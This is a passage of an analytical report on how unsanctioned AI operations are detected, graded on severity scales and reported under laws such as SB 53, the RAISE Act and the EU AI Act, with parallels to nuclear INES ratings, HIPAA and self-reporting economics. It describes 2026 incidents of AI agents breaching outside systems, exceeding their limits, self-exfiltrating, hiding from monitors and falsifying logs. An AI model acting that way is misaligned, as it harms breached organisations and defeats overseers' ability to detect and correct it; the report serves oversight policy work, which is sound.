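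Several investigations may establish the missing dates. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A US House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and to consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime. It also started a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency.

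Later findings can change early accounts. In September, Marles said the agents' visits to three other Australian websites seemed "entirely normal". According to the timeline from the November documents, the Medicare agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those organizations, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The failed attempt doesn't add to the known damage, but it means the agent tried to exceed its limits at more than one place.

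The independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research focused mostly on 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's investigation process, so it does not establish how long warning signs went unrecognized inside the company. The public dates for these events come mainly from OpenAI, which had access to the records but also an interest in how its response looked. California's lawsuit against the company may make more internal records public.

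### The incidents missing from the record

The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so it cannot show how often AI systems operate without permission unnoticed, or how long such operations usually last. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered. These sites were not yet in the public record a week earlier, when the report on the German wiki came out.

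The recorded delays also depend on how people found the known cases. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that followed the same breach. If Hugging Face had missed the agents, both searches might have started later, and the recorded delays would have been longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI for defense. Hugging Face's two-day delay may be a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a small business would notice.

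Recent incidents further bias the record toward short delays, because operations that take longer to notice are not yet in it. Suppose 100 operations start on the same day, and people notice half of them after 10 days and the other half after 100. A table made on day 60 would contain 50 operations, all with a delay of 10 days. Similarly, an operation that began in October 2026 could appear in the record by early December only if somebody had noticed it within about two months.

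Counts of test runs do not show how many cases the reviewers missed, or how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are also hard to compare. Anthropic found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a model got online from a supposedly sealed test and entered somebody else's systems. The British institute counted unauthorized actions in general, by agents that had permission to use the internet, and found them in about one in 12 runs.

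A second, independent search could give a rough idea of what the first one missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. If one team finds *n*₁ cases, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if a second team also found six runs in Anthropic's records, but only three of them were among the first six, the estimate would be 6 × 6 / 3 = 12. The teams would have found nine different runs between them, which would suggest that about three remained undiscovered. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts, so this comparison may be possible. The estimate would be too low if the same runs were hard for both teams to recognize, and it could not count operations that left no transcript.

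## How severity scales and reporting laws treat detection

Nuclear regulators have decades of practice in grading events in which something dangerous is missing. They use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched in 1990. Under INES, a missing radioactive source often gets a lower rating after somebody finds it. AI severity scales and reporting laws treat discovery quite differently.

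### Lost and found radioactive sources

INES has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Its designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4, and the Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7.

To rate a lost radioactive source, officials first divide its activity *A*, the rate at which its atoms decay, by *D*, the activity above which a source of that material could severely injure people if not managed safely. The ratio determines the source's danger category. Category 1, the most dangerous, covers ratios of 1,000 or more, Category 2 covers 10 to 1,000, Category 3 covers 1 to 10, and Category 4 covers 0.01 to 1. The table gives the main ratings from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

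| Situation | Category 4 | Category 2 or 3 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen, not yet recovered | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Missing, then recovered intact in an area under control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Located, exposed nobody, and left in a safe or inaccessible place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Found, including sources that had escaped regulation | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

In one worked example, thieves stole an industrial radiography device containing 4 terabecquerels of iridium-192. The value of *D* for iridium-192 is 0.08 terabecquerels, so the ratio was 50, which put the source in Category 2 and the theft at Level 2. A day later, searchers found the device in a ditch beside a highway with its shielding undamaged. Officials believed it had exposed nobody to radiation and lowered the rating to Level 1. They knew of no harm at either rating, but by the second they had much better grounds for believing that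 none had occurred.

The IAEA's scale includes harmless events because, if only actual consequences counted, the great majority of events would be at Level 0 and a serious failure could get the same rating as a trivial one. Officials also consider what could have happened and how many safety measures were still working. An event without actual consequences can reach Level 3 at most, however dangerous the source.

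### Does INES grade by knowledge?

The table does not show that undetected operation deserves a higher severity level, because the owner of a stolen source usually knows that it is gone, and a loss goes unrated until somebody notices it. The owner has detected the loss but cannot contain the source, because nobody knows where it is or who is near it. The closest AI parallel is a developer that knows somebody has copied a model's weights but cannot find the copy.

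Orphan sources are a better parallel for an unsanctioned copy that nobody knows about. The IAEA's *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004) defines them as sources that are dangerous enough to need regulation but are not under it, for instance because somebody lost, abandoned or stole them. A scrap dealer may find one that no authority was looking for. The discovery of a Category 1 source is rated Level 2 or 3, and the lower level fits better if shielding, locks or warning signs still protected people. The discovery alone doesn't lower the rating, but it lets officials see the source's condition, which the rating depends on.

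When a lost radioactive source is found, the IAEA tells officials to re-rate the event by considering where the source was found and how it got there, its condition, how long it was lost, and how many people it may have exposed. The new rating can be higher or lower. The length of the loss counts as evidence about what may have happened, but the IAEA does not tie any number of days to a level. Applied to AI, this approach would support giving a high provisional grade to a copy that a developer cannot locate, then revising the grade once investigators have examined the copy.

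The IAEA lets officials give an event a higher INES rating if it reveals a poor safety culture, so weak oversight can raise the rating. In one example, a radiation technician's badge recorded 54 millisieverts in a single month, and the hospital did nothing until inspectors noticed. The investigation concluded that she had never received the dose, but officials still rated the event at Level 1 because the hospital had failed to monitor its exposure records and follow up on an unusual reading. An AI developer that didn't read its logs would be in much the same position, even if no agent had misbehaved.

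This conflicts with the view that weak oversight should affect blame but not severity. INES can do this because its lowest levels measure more than severity. The IAEA explains that events without consequences are rated because they made an accident more likely. Anyone who uses those levels for AI is therefore also measuring the probability of an accident, and should label the levels accordingly.

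At the top of the scale, early detection may not change the grade. The IAEA rates large releases by the amount of radioactive material that escapes rather than by the doses people receive, because a well-run evacuation can keep doses low even after a very serious accident. An AI scale built the same way would count the copies or credentials that escaped, and would not lower the grade if responders limited the damage quickly.

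INES is a tool for informing the public. The IAEA warns against using it to decide on emergency measures, whereas Gruetzemacher's response classes are meant for that purpose. The IAEA asks countries to give a provisional rating when details are missing, explain any later change, and share information about serious events internationally within 24 hours if possible.

### What an unrecognized source did in Goiânia

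In September 1987, people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* lists the accident at Level 5 and reports that four people died and six received doses of a few gray, enough to cause severe radiation sickness.

A worked example in the INES manual closely matches the accident. A private clinic moved to a new building, left a machine containing caesium-137 behind, and did not tell the licensing authority. After workers had partly demolished the old building, two people took the source home as scrap and ruptured it. A junkyard owner who bought the remains noticed the material glowing blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. After five days a number of people were ill, but nobody recognized the cause at first.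 One of them linked the illnesses to the source and took what was left of it to the public health department.

Many people had seen the material by then, but none knew what it was, so nobody able to act had detected the danger. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar but milder position in June 2026, when they saw their agents' activity and took it for an ordinary test. After a local physicist in Goiânia measured the radiation, he got two areas evacuated, and the authorities soon identified the other contaminated sites. The IAEA's *Response to a lost or stolen potentially dangerous source* assigns the first steps to the "first responsible person to become aware of the event", but for days no responsible person in Goiânia was aware of it.

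The source in the example held 51 terabecquerels, and *D* for caesium-137 is 0.1, so the ratio was 510. The manual's table would have put a report that such a source was missing at Level 2. The accident was rated Level 5 because of the deaths. One death would have put it at Level 4, and the IAEA adds a level because four people died. The rating doesn't directly count the five days of ignorance, but they raised it by giving the material time to spread from hand to hand.

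### Where AI scales would put a harmless hidden copy

Suppose a copy of a model runs for ten days on its developer's cluster without permission, does no damage, and is then discovered. Three AI severity scales would treat this case differently.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts loss of control into three categories, Deviation, Bounded and Strict, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the loss of control affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started.

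Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, depends more on how detectable a process is than on whether anyone has detected it. Nobody can interrupt a process they don't know about, but they define persistence by how difficult interruption is, and the obstacles they name are missing technical knowledge, scarce resources and poor coordination. A copy that hides from every monitor is hard to stop even for people who suspect it exists, whereas a copy that appears on an unopened chart is easy to stop once someone looks at the chart.

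In practice the playbook cannot separate the two axes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They then used each scenario's cost for both severity and persistence. An event that costs *x* dollars scores:

100 · log₁₀(*x*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs a dollar scores 0, and human extinction, valued at $550 trillion, scores 100. Loss of control begins at about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. If the hidden copy used $10,000 of computing time, it would score 27 on both axes and count as a Deviation, even if staff had watched it from the first day.

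Stix and colleagues recognize the problem of events whose harm has yet to appear. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may be unable to say when they lost control, and they accept that some Deviations could be early warnings of something much worse. But they set Deviations aside for the rest of the playbook. A planner worried about hidden operation would have to treat it as the start of a more severe scenario, because the hidden copy by itself would rate as having almost no severity.

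The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels depend much more on what people have observed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which raise the alert as signs of a threat accumulate. It uses seven indicators, including deception, scheming, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 adds widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and harm is occurring at scale.

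While nobody knows about the copy, it cannot affect the level, so without other evidence the world would be at Level 0 even with an unsanctioned system running. Finding the copy would raise the level, probably to 2 if it had been running in ordinary use, because it would be an isolated case of unauthorized resource use. Raising the level on detection is reasonable for a warning system, which is meant to show how much evidence of danger people have, but it makes the levels a poor measure of how severe an operation is before anyone finds it.

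If the copy had also hidden itself, it would show at least two indicators, which points to Level 3. It might even reach Level 4, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues join the criteria for that level with semicolons and an "and/or", so it is unclear whether strategic concealment is enough without widespread incidents or harm. They also cite experiments in which models hid their reasoning, and behavior seen only in experiments belongs at Level 1. The institute later rated the summer's breaches Level 2 and counted deception toward that rating, so it evidently does not treat all deception as Level 4 concealment.

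Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the scheme. By the time the evidence supports Level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale, and the time between detection and intervention may be too short to contain them. They recommend continuous monitoring after release and take no position on the current level.

MIT researchers run an AI incident tracker that grades incidents only by harm. According to the MIT Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, property damage and financial loss. The incidents come from a public database, so an operation nobody knows about gets no grade. A harmless copy of an AI that somebody found and reported would presumably get a 1 for every kind of harm, regardless of how long it had run or how well it had hidden.

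| Scale | While nobody knows | After discovery, with no damage | If the copy also hid itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No event to place | Deviation | Still Deviation at low cost |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No effect on the level | Probably Level 2 | Level 3, possibly Level 4 |
| MIT | No record | Probably 1 | Probably 1 |

None of the three scales has a higher level for operation that went unnoticed. Concealment affects the level on the institute's scale, but only after somebody has found evidence of it.

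### Escalating before anyone has confirmed harm

A severity grade matters most when somebody has to act on it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The rules put eight criteria in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope, with any legal exceptions for areas such as military use.
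3. The incident is one of a few kinds that call for immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, removal of a model's weights, or loss of developer control.
4. The incident belongs to a pattern with a shared cause, in which case assessors grade the whole pattern.
5. Harm of a recognized kind has reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident takes cooperation between countries.
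7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that others may share.

Depending on the answers, assessors escalate the incident, send an alert, or discard it. Of the ten cases, they escalated five, sent alerts for two, and discarded three.

The third criterion bears most directly on hidden operation because it applies whether or not anyone knows of any damage. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify the criterion by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. For example, a developer may learn that somebody has taken a model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international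 response?*, Gomez and Machado warn that rules requiring proof of harm would typically reveal such cases only after the harm had spread.

Under this criterion, loss of control is enough, so a developer would escalate a newly found copy whether it had run unnoticed for an hour or a month. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and did not make duration a separate one, because it already counts toward severity and reversibility. This is close to the position that only consequences should be graded, except that loss of control counts as a consequence.

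The test provides little evidence of how the criterion would work for a hidden copy. The only loss-of-control case was the agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its code, and that case led to an alert. Assessors would still have to decide whether a developer has lost control of a copy that it could find and shut down as soon as it looked. The people who designed the rules also ran the test, and they accept that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

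Gomez and colleagues then compared their rules with the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, as both stood in April 2026, and found that most of the legal triggers require harm. They also describe a "detection asymmetry": developers are almost the only ones who can see most kinds of AI hazard before harm occurs, but they have the least reason to report them. The people best placed to judge the harm often cannot see what led to it.

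### What the laws require developers to report

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. They have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, with harmful results such as death or injury
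- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The last kind is the only one that doesn't depend on harm. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California's law gives legal weight to concealment by the system, but not to people's failure to notice it. Suppose two harmless copies run for a month. One feeds false data to the monitoring software, while the other stays unnoticed because nobody checks. The developer might have to report the first copy once it learned of the deception, but it would have no duty to report the second.

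The second restriction leaves much to judgment. An agent that falsified its log to hide a failed shortcut has deceived its developer, but a company could argue that this is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Falsifying the log would look more serious if the agent had done it to hide a second copy of itself.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to report events such as the escape of a model's weights or autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if the events gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A developer might have had to report a copy that had done no harm, based only on the risk. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act much closer to SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident. They therefore narrowed the act's coverage of unsanctioned operation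 that has not hurt anyone.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. Gomez and colleagues consider the fundamental-rights clause a partial exception to the harm requirement, but find it hard to apply because a developer would first have to work out which laws are relevant and what a breach would look like in its data.

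Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for these reports. One of its categories, serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model removes its own weights. This is the closest thing in Europe to a reporting requirement for unsanctioned operation itself. It is less clear whether a self-exfiltration that harmed nobody would qualify, since the Code builds on the Act's definition of a serious incident.

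### When the deadline starts

| Rule | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
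| Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

Under all four rules, the deadline runs from some form of knowledge of the incident, so late detection does not reduce the time allowed to report. If one developer discovers a reportable incident on day 1 and another discovers the same kind of incident on day 60, SB 53 gives them until about day 16 and day 75, respectively. If both report on their deadlines, both comply, although the authorities learn of the second incident about two months later than the first.

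The choice of starting point can move a reporting deadline by several days. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement. The Code's five-day rule counts from awareness of the model's involvement, so if it had applied to the breach, the deadline would have been around 25 July. Counting from awareness of the incident would have put the deadline around 21 July, the day OpenAI made its disclosure.

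A 15-day limit would have mattered more in the Medicare case. Counted from the security team's record of 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government. But a breach without known injury or serious damage probably doesn't meet most of these triggers, so a company in OpenAI's position might not have had a deadline.

These rules also do not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see an alert, a manager may decide it is harmless, and a lawyer may learn of it a month later. "Discovery" could reasonably mean any of these moments, while "determining" that an incident occurred suggests a later point, after somebody has assessed the evidence.

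### Treating a company as if it knew

The breach notification rule of HIPAA, the US federal law on health privacy, requires hospitals and insurers to tell patients when somebody has gained improper access to their records. They must do so without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The rule treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Lawyers call the second kind of knowledge constructive knowledge.

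Suppose an intruder enters a hospital's records on 1 March. A prudent hospital would have noticed by 8 March, but this one doesn't read its logs until 1 June. If only actual knowledge counted, the hospital's 60 days to tell its patients would end on 31 July. With constructive knowledge, the 60 days run from 8 March, when it should have noticed, and end on 7 May, before it knows about the breach.

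The rule also treats an organization as knowing about a breach if any member of its workforce or any agent acting for it knows, apart from the person who committed the breach. If AI developers were under such a rule, OpenAI would have counted as knowing about its agents' message-passing once one of its teams noticed it in late May, whatever the company's leaders understood at the time.

When somebody has improperly used or obtained records, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The organization has to consider how sensitive the records were, who got them, whether that person viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. The presumption applies even if no patient was harmed. The AI laws could adopt a similar presumption, which would require a developer to report an unsanctioned copy with a month of missing logs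 unless it could show that the copy had probably done nothing serious.

Constructive knowledge, meaning what an organization would have known with reasonable diligence, changes the reporting deadline and the organization's liability, but not the severity of the breach. HIPAA's penalty tiers likewise depend on how much the organization is at fault. The lowest tier is for organizations that did not know of a violation and would not have known even with reasonable diligence, and the highest is for willful neglect that they fail to correct. Ignorance therefore counts in an organization's favor only when reasonable diligence would not have revealed the violation.

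SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Article 73 and the Code of Practice contain no equivalent of HIPAA's diligence clause. New York's June 2025 bill came closer, because its 72-hour reporting period could start when a developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A developer that knew those facts could not have gained time by refusing to conclude that there had been an incident. But the provision would not have covered facts in logs that nobody had read.

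European rules address unread logs through separate monitoring duties. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform in use. Companies that sign the Code also agree to look for serious incidents in outside sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases. A developer that never looked could breach these duties, but its deadline for reporting an incident would still not have started.

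A diligence clause could have brought forward the reporting deadline for the earliest of Anthropic's breaches, which went unnoticed from April until late July. A 15-day deadline that ran from actual discovery would have expired in the second week of August. Under a diligence clause, if a regulator decided that a careful developer would have noticed the breach by 1 May, the deadline would have been 16 May, more than two months before anyone at Anthropic looked.

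To decide this, the regulator would have to judge what reasonable oversight would have caught, which is close to the judgment behind METR's tiers. A diligence clause would therefore bring the deadline forward for a copy that any competent check would have revealed, but not for one hidden too well for reasonable diligence to find, even if the hidden copy was more dangerous.

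## How grading by detection affects monitoring and reporting

A regulator has to learn of unsanctioned operation before it can judge whether reasonable oversight would have caught it. Regulators usually learn of it only if developers look for it and report what they find. Severity grades can affect whether developers do either, because companies care how severe their incidents look.

If a scale gives a higher severity grade to operations that went unnoticed for a long time, a developer that watches its agents closely would benefit, since it would catch most operations early and get lower grades. A developer that discovers an old operation would be worse off for reporting it, because the report would also reveal how long the developer had missed it. A developer that never looks would be little affected, because it would have nothing to report and would get the higher grade only if somebody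 outside found the operation.

Two examples with invented numbers show how large these effects can be. In both, the grade leads to a penalty of 10 for late discovery and 2 for prompt discovery. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or bad publicity. If the developer doesn't report an operation, outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding it.

### When a developer finds an old operation

In the first example, a developer searches its records and finds that a copy of its model ran without permission for three months. If the company reports the copy, it receives the penalty of 10. If it stays silent, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The expected penalty is five times as high for reporting as for silence, although a report might let other organizations replace stolen passwords.

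Let *R* be the penalty for reporting, *S* the penalty if outsiders find an operation that the developer kept quiet about, and *p* the chance that they find it. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if:

*R* < *p* · *S*

If the penalty for reporting (*R*) is 10 and the chance of detection (*p*) is 0.2, reporting has the lower expected penalty only if the penalty for being caught after staying silent exceeds 50. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the penalty for silence at 10 and lower the penalty for reporting to less than 2.

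The required penalty for silence grows as outsiders become less likely to find the operation. It is 20 if they have an even chance of finding it, and 200 if the chance is 5 percent. Outsiders can see little of an operation inside a developer's own cluster, so the cases that matter most here would need the largest penalties. Legislators may not allow penalties that large. SB 53, for instance, caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a leading developer.

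In this example, even a developer that discovers an operation promptly has little reason to report it. Reporting brings a penalty of 2. If the developer says nothing and outsiders find the operation months later, they will probably treat it as a late discovery, so silence also has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The developer could also report the old copy but give a false starting date, which would reduce its penalty from 10 to 2. A regulator would need the developer's logs to check the date. If the grade depends on how long an operation ran unnoticed, a developer benefits from keeping logs for only a short time, unless missing records also raise the grade.

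### When a developer decides whether to look

In the second example, the developer has not yet looked for unsanctioned operations. There is a one in two chance that one occurs during the year, and monitoring that would catch it promptly costs 3.

The developer expects to pay much less if it doesn't monitor (0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1) than if it monitors and reports what it finds (3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4).

The penalty for late discovery is five times the penalty for prompt discovery, but outsiders find only one in five unreported operations. The expected penalty is therefore 1 whether or not the developer looks, so the two choices differ only in the cost of monitoring. The table shows the effect of changing the penalty for operations that outsiders find while keeping the penalty for prompt discovery at 2.

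| Penalty when outsiders find the operation | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 6 | 4 |

The first row shows a scale that ignores detection. Raising the penalty for late discovery from 2 to 10 makes monitoring slightly more attractive, but the penalty has to exceed 40 before monitoring is worthwhile. Removing the penalty for prompt discovery would not make it worthwhile either, because monitoring would still carry a burden of 3.

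Whether monitoring is worthwhile for society is a separate question, because a penalty is a cost to the developer but not in itself a harm to society. Suppose an operation does *b* more harm when nobody notices it promptly. Monitoring then prevents *b*/2 of harm on average, so it is worth its cost of 3 if *b* is above 6. The developer would reach the same conclusion if it suffered all of that harm itself. OpenAI suffered some of it in July 2026, when it had to rebuild a cloud cluster. But much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on other people, so a developer that considers only its own costs will monitor too little.

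A regulator could instead penalize developers for inadequate monitoring, whether or not an operation occurs. If it inspected one developer in four each year and fined those without adequate monitoring more than 12, not looking would cost a developer more than 4.

### Penalties that discourage internal policing

Economists studied this problem long before it arose for AI, mostly in cases of corporate crime and pollution. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considers a company that is liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it tried to prevent them. Policing its employees discourages some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur, which the company then pays for.

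Suppose a company's employees would commit ten crimes without internal policing, and the authorities would discover 20 percent of them. The company would expect to pay two fines. With internal policing, employees commit only seven crimes, but the authorities discover 40 percent of them because the company now has records and witnesses, so it expects to pay 2.8 fines. Policing prevents three crimes but costs the company more in expected fines, in addition to the cost of the policing itself. Doubling the fine would double the difference in expected fines and make policing even less attractive.

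Monitoring can reduce misconduct, but it can also produce evidence against the company that does it, so Arlen proposes making the fine depend on how much effort the company put into monitoring. The same problem applies fairly well to AI developers. An agent may not fear punishment as an employee would, but a developer that monitors its agents can interrupt them and change their training, so monitoring can still reduce the number of unsanctioned operations. It also produces logs that a regulator or a plaintiff could later demand.

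### What self-reporting can save

A lower penalty for companies that report themselves need not weaken deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, people commit harmful acts and the authorities catch only some of them. If an offender has a 20 percent chance of paying 10, the expected penalty is 2, so the authorities can offer a guaranteed penalty just under 2 to anyone who comes forward. Offenders accept, and committing the act is hardly more attractive than before.

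The offer means that the authorities don't have to detect people who report themselves. It also gives offenders a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. But the model assumes that people know what they have done, so it applies to a developer that has already found an unsanctioned copy, not to one that has nothing to report because it has never looked.

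Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that self-reporting leads to more clean-up. A company that keeps quiet about pollution pays for a costly clean-up only if the authorities catch it, while a company that reports itself cleans up whether or not it would have been caught. If a clean-up would prevent 5 units of further harm and the authorities catch one silent company in five, clean-up prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per silent company and 5 units per company that reports itself.

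This advantage may be larger for AI than for pollution, because the organizations an agent has entered have to do part of the clean-up themselves. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models had entered learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them. If a penalty discouraged such contact, it would prolong the harm that the higher grade was meant to measure.

### Companies that have to look before they can know

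*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that don't know whether they are breaking the rules until they investigate. One example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which discovered through a costly review of its own operations that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed, although it would never have known of the violations without the review.

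In the model, a company first decides whether to investigate and then whether to fix what it finds. Investigating reveals the whole problem, and fixing it removes all the harm. The company cares only about its own costs. The main assumption is that a regulator is more likely to discover a problem if the company has investigated it, for instance because the investigation left documents or an employee talked.

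- *h* is the harm if nobody fixes the problem.
- *c* is the cost of fixing it.
- *i* is the cost of investigating.
- *p*₀ is the chance that the regulator discovers the problem if the company has not investigated.
- *p*₁ is the higher chance if it has.

The problem is worth fixing if *c* is less than *h*. Since nobody knows the harm beforehand, investigating is worthwhile for society if its cost is less than the average saving from problems worth fixing:

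*i* < ∫ (*h* − *c*) d*P*, over problems with *c* < *h*

Here *P* describes how likely each possible problem is. To make a company that has investigated fix the right problems, the regulator sets the fine *F* so that the expected fine equals the harm, or *p*₁ · *F* = *h*. But the company then investigates only if:

*i* < ∫ (*p*₀*F* − *c*) d*P*, over problems with *c* < *h*, minus ∫ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* d*P*, over the rest

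The company investigates too little for two reasons. By investigating and fixing a problem, it avoids an expected fine of only *p*₀*F*, which is less than the harm. And if it finds a problem that costs too much to fix, investigating has only made a fine more likely.

For example, suppose a problem would do harm worth 100, and the regulator discovers it 30 percent of the time if the company has investigated and 15 percent of the time otherwise. Investigating costs 20 and fixing the problem costs 40, so doing both would prevent harm of 100 for 60. The fine is 100 / 0.3, or about 333. A company that does nothing expects to pay only 0.15 × 333 = 50, which is less than 60, so it has no financial reason to investigate.

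Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the regulator could solve this by doubling the fine, to about 667 in this example, for companies that have not investigated. The expected fine is then 100 whether or not the company has investigated, so spending 60 to find and fix the problem becomes the cheapest choice. But the regulator would have to know which companies had investigated, and it often won't.

Lateness is poor evidence that a developer did not look, which weakens the proposal to avoid this problem by giving late discoveries a higher grade. Anthropic found its old incidents because it had searched its test records, whereas a company that reviewed nothing would have found none. Basing the grade on lateness would therefore penalize Anthropic for searching as well as for its earlier neglect.

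### Other signs that a company has looked

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three things a regulator can observe instead. One is how it discovered the violation. In their example, regulators catch 30 percent of the companies that have investigated, and 70 percent of those cases involve a revealing internal document. They catch 15 percent of the companies that have not investigated, and only 20 percent of those cases involve one. If the fine is lower when there is a document and much higher when there isn't, both kinds of company can face an expected fine equal to the harm.

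The article gives the two fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but the first figure seems to be a mistake, because the article's equations give 1⅓. With that correction, a company that has investigated expects to pay 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm, and a company that hasn't expects to pay 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm.

The equivalent for AI would be a lower penalty when the evidence comes from the developer's own monitoring and a higher one when the developer has no record of the operation. Developers would then have a reason to keep logs, which ordinary liability discourages. They might also keep logs that nobody used, so a regulator would have to check that they were using the logs to monitor their systems.

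The regulator could also make the fine depend on disclosure. A developer that reports an operation would pay a fine equal to the harm, and one whose operation the regulator finds first would pay the harm divided by *p*₀. If the harm is 2 and *p*₀ is 20 percent, the fines are 2 and 10. These are the same penalties as in the examples above, but the fine of 2 now applies to any operation the developer reports, even one it found late. A developer that finds an old operation can report it and pay 2, or stay silent and risk paying 10. Reporting is probably cheaper, because the developer's own investigation is likely to have raised the chance of discovery above 20 percent, which makes the expected fine for staying silent more than 2.

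The fine for a reported incident still equals the harm, so a developer whose agents did more damage during a long delay would pay more. By reporting, the developer would avoid only the extra charge that makes up for cases the regulator misses. This removes much of the conflict between penalizing bad outcomes and encouraging reports.

Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones, and that a company that had not investigated might invent a moderate violation for the same reason. The regulator would also have to stay ready to investigate companies that report nothing, since some of them will have stayed silent because they never looked for violations.

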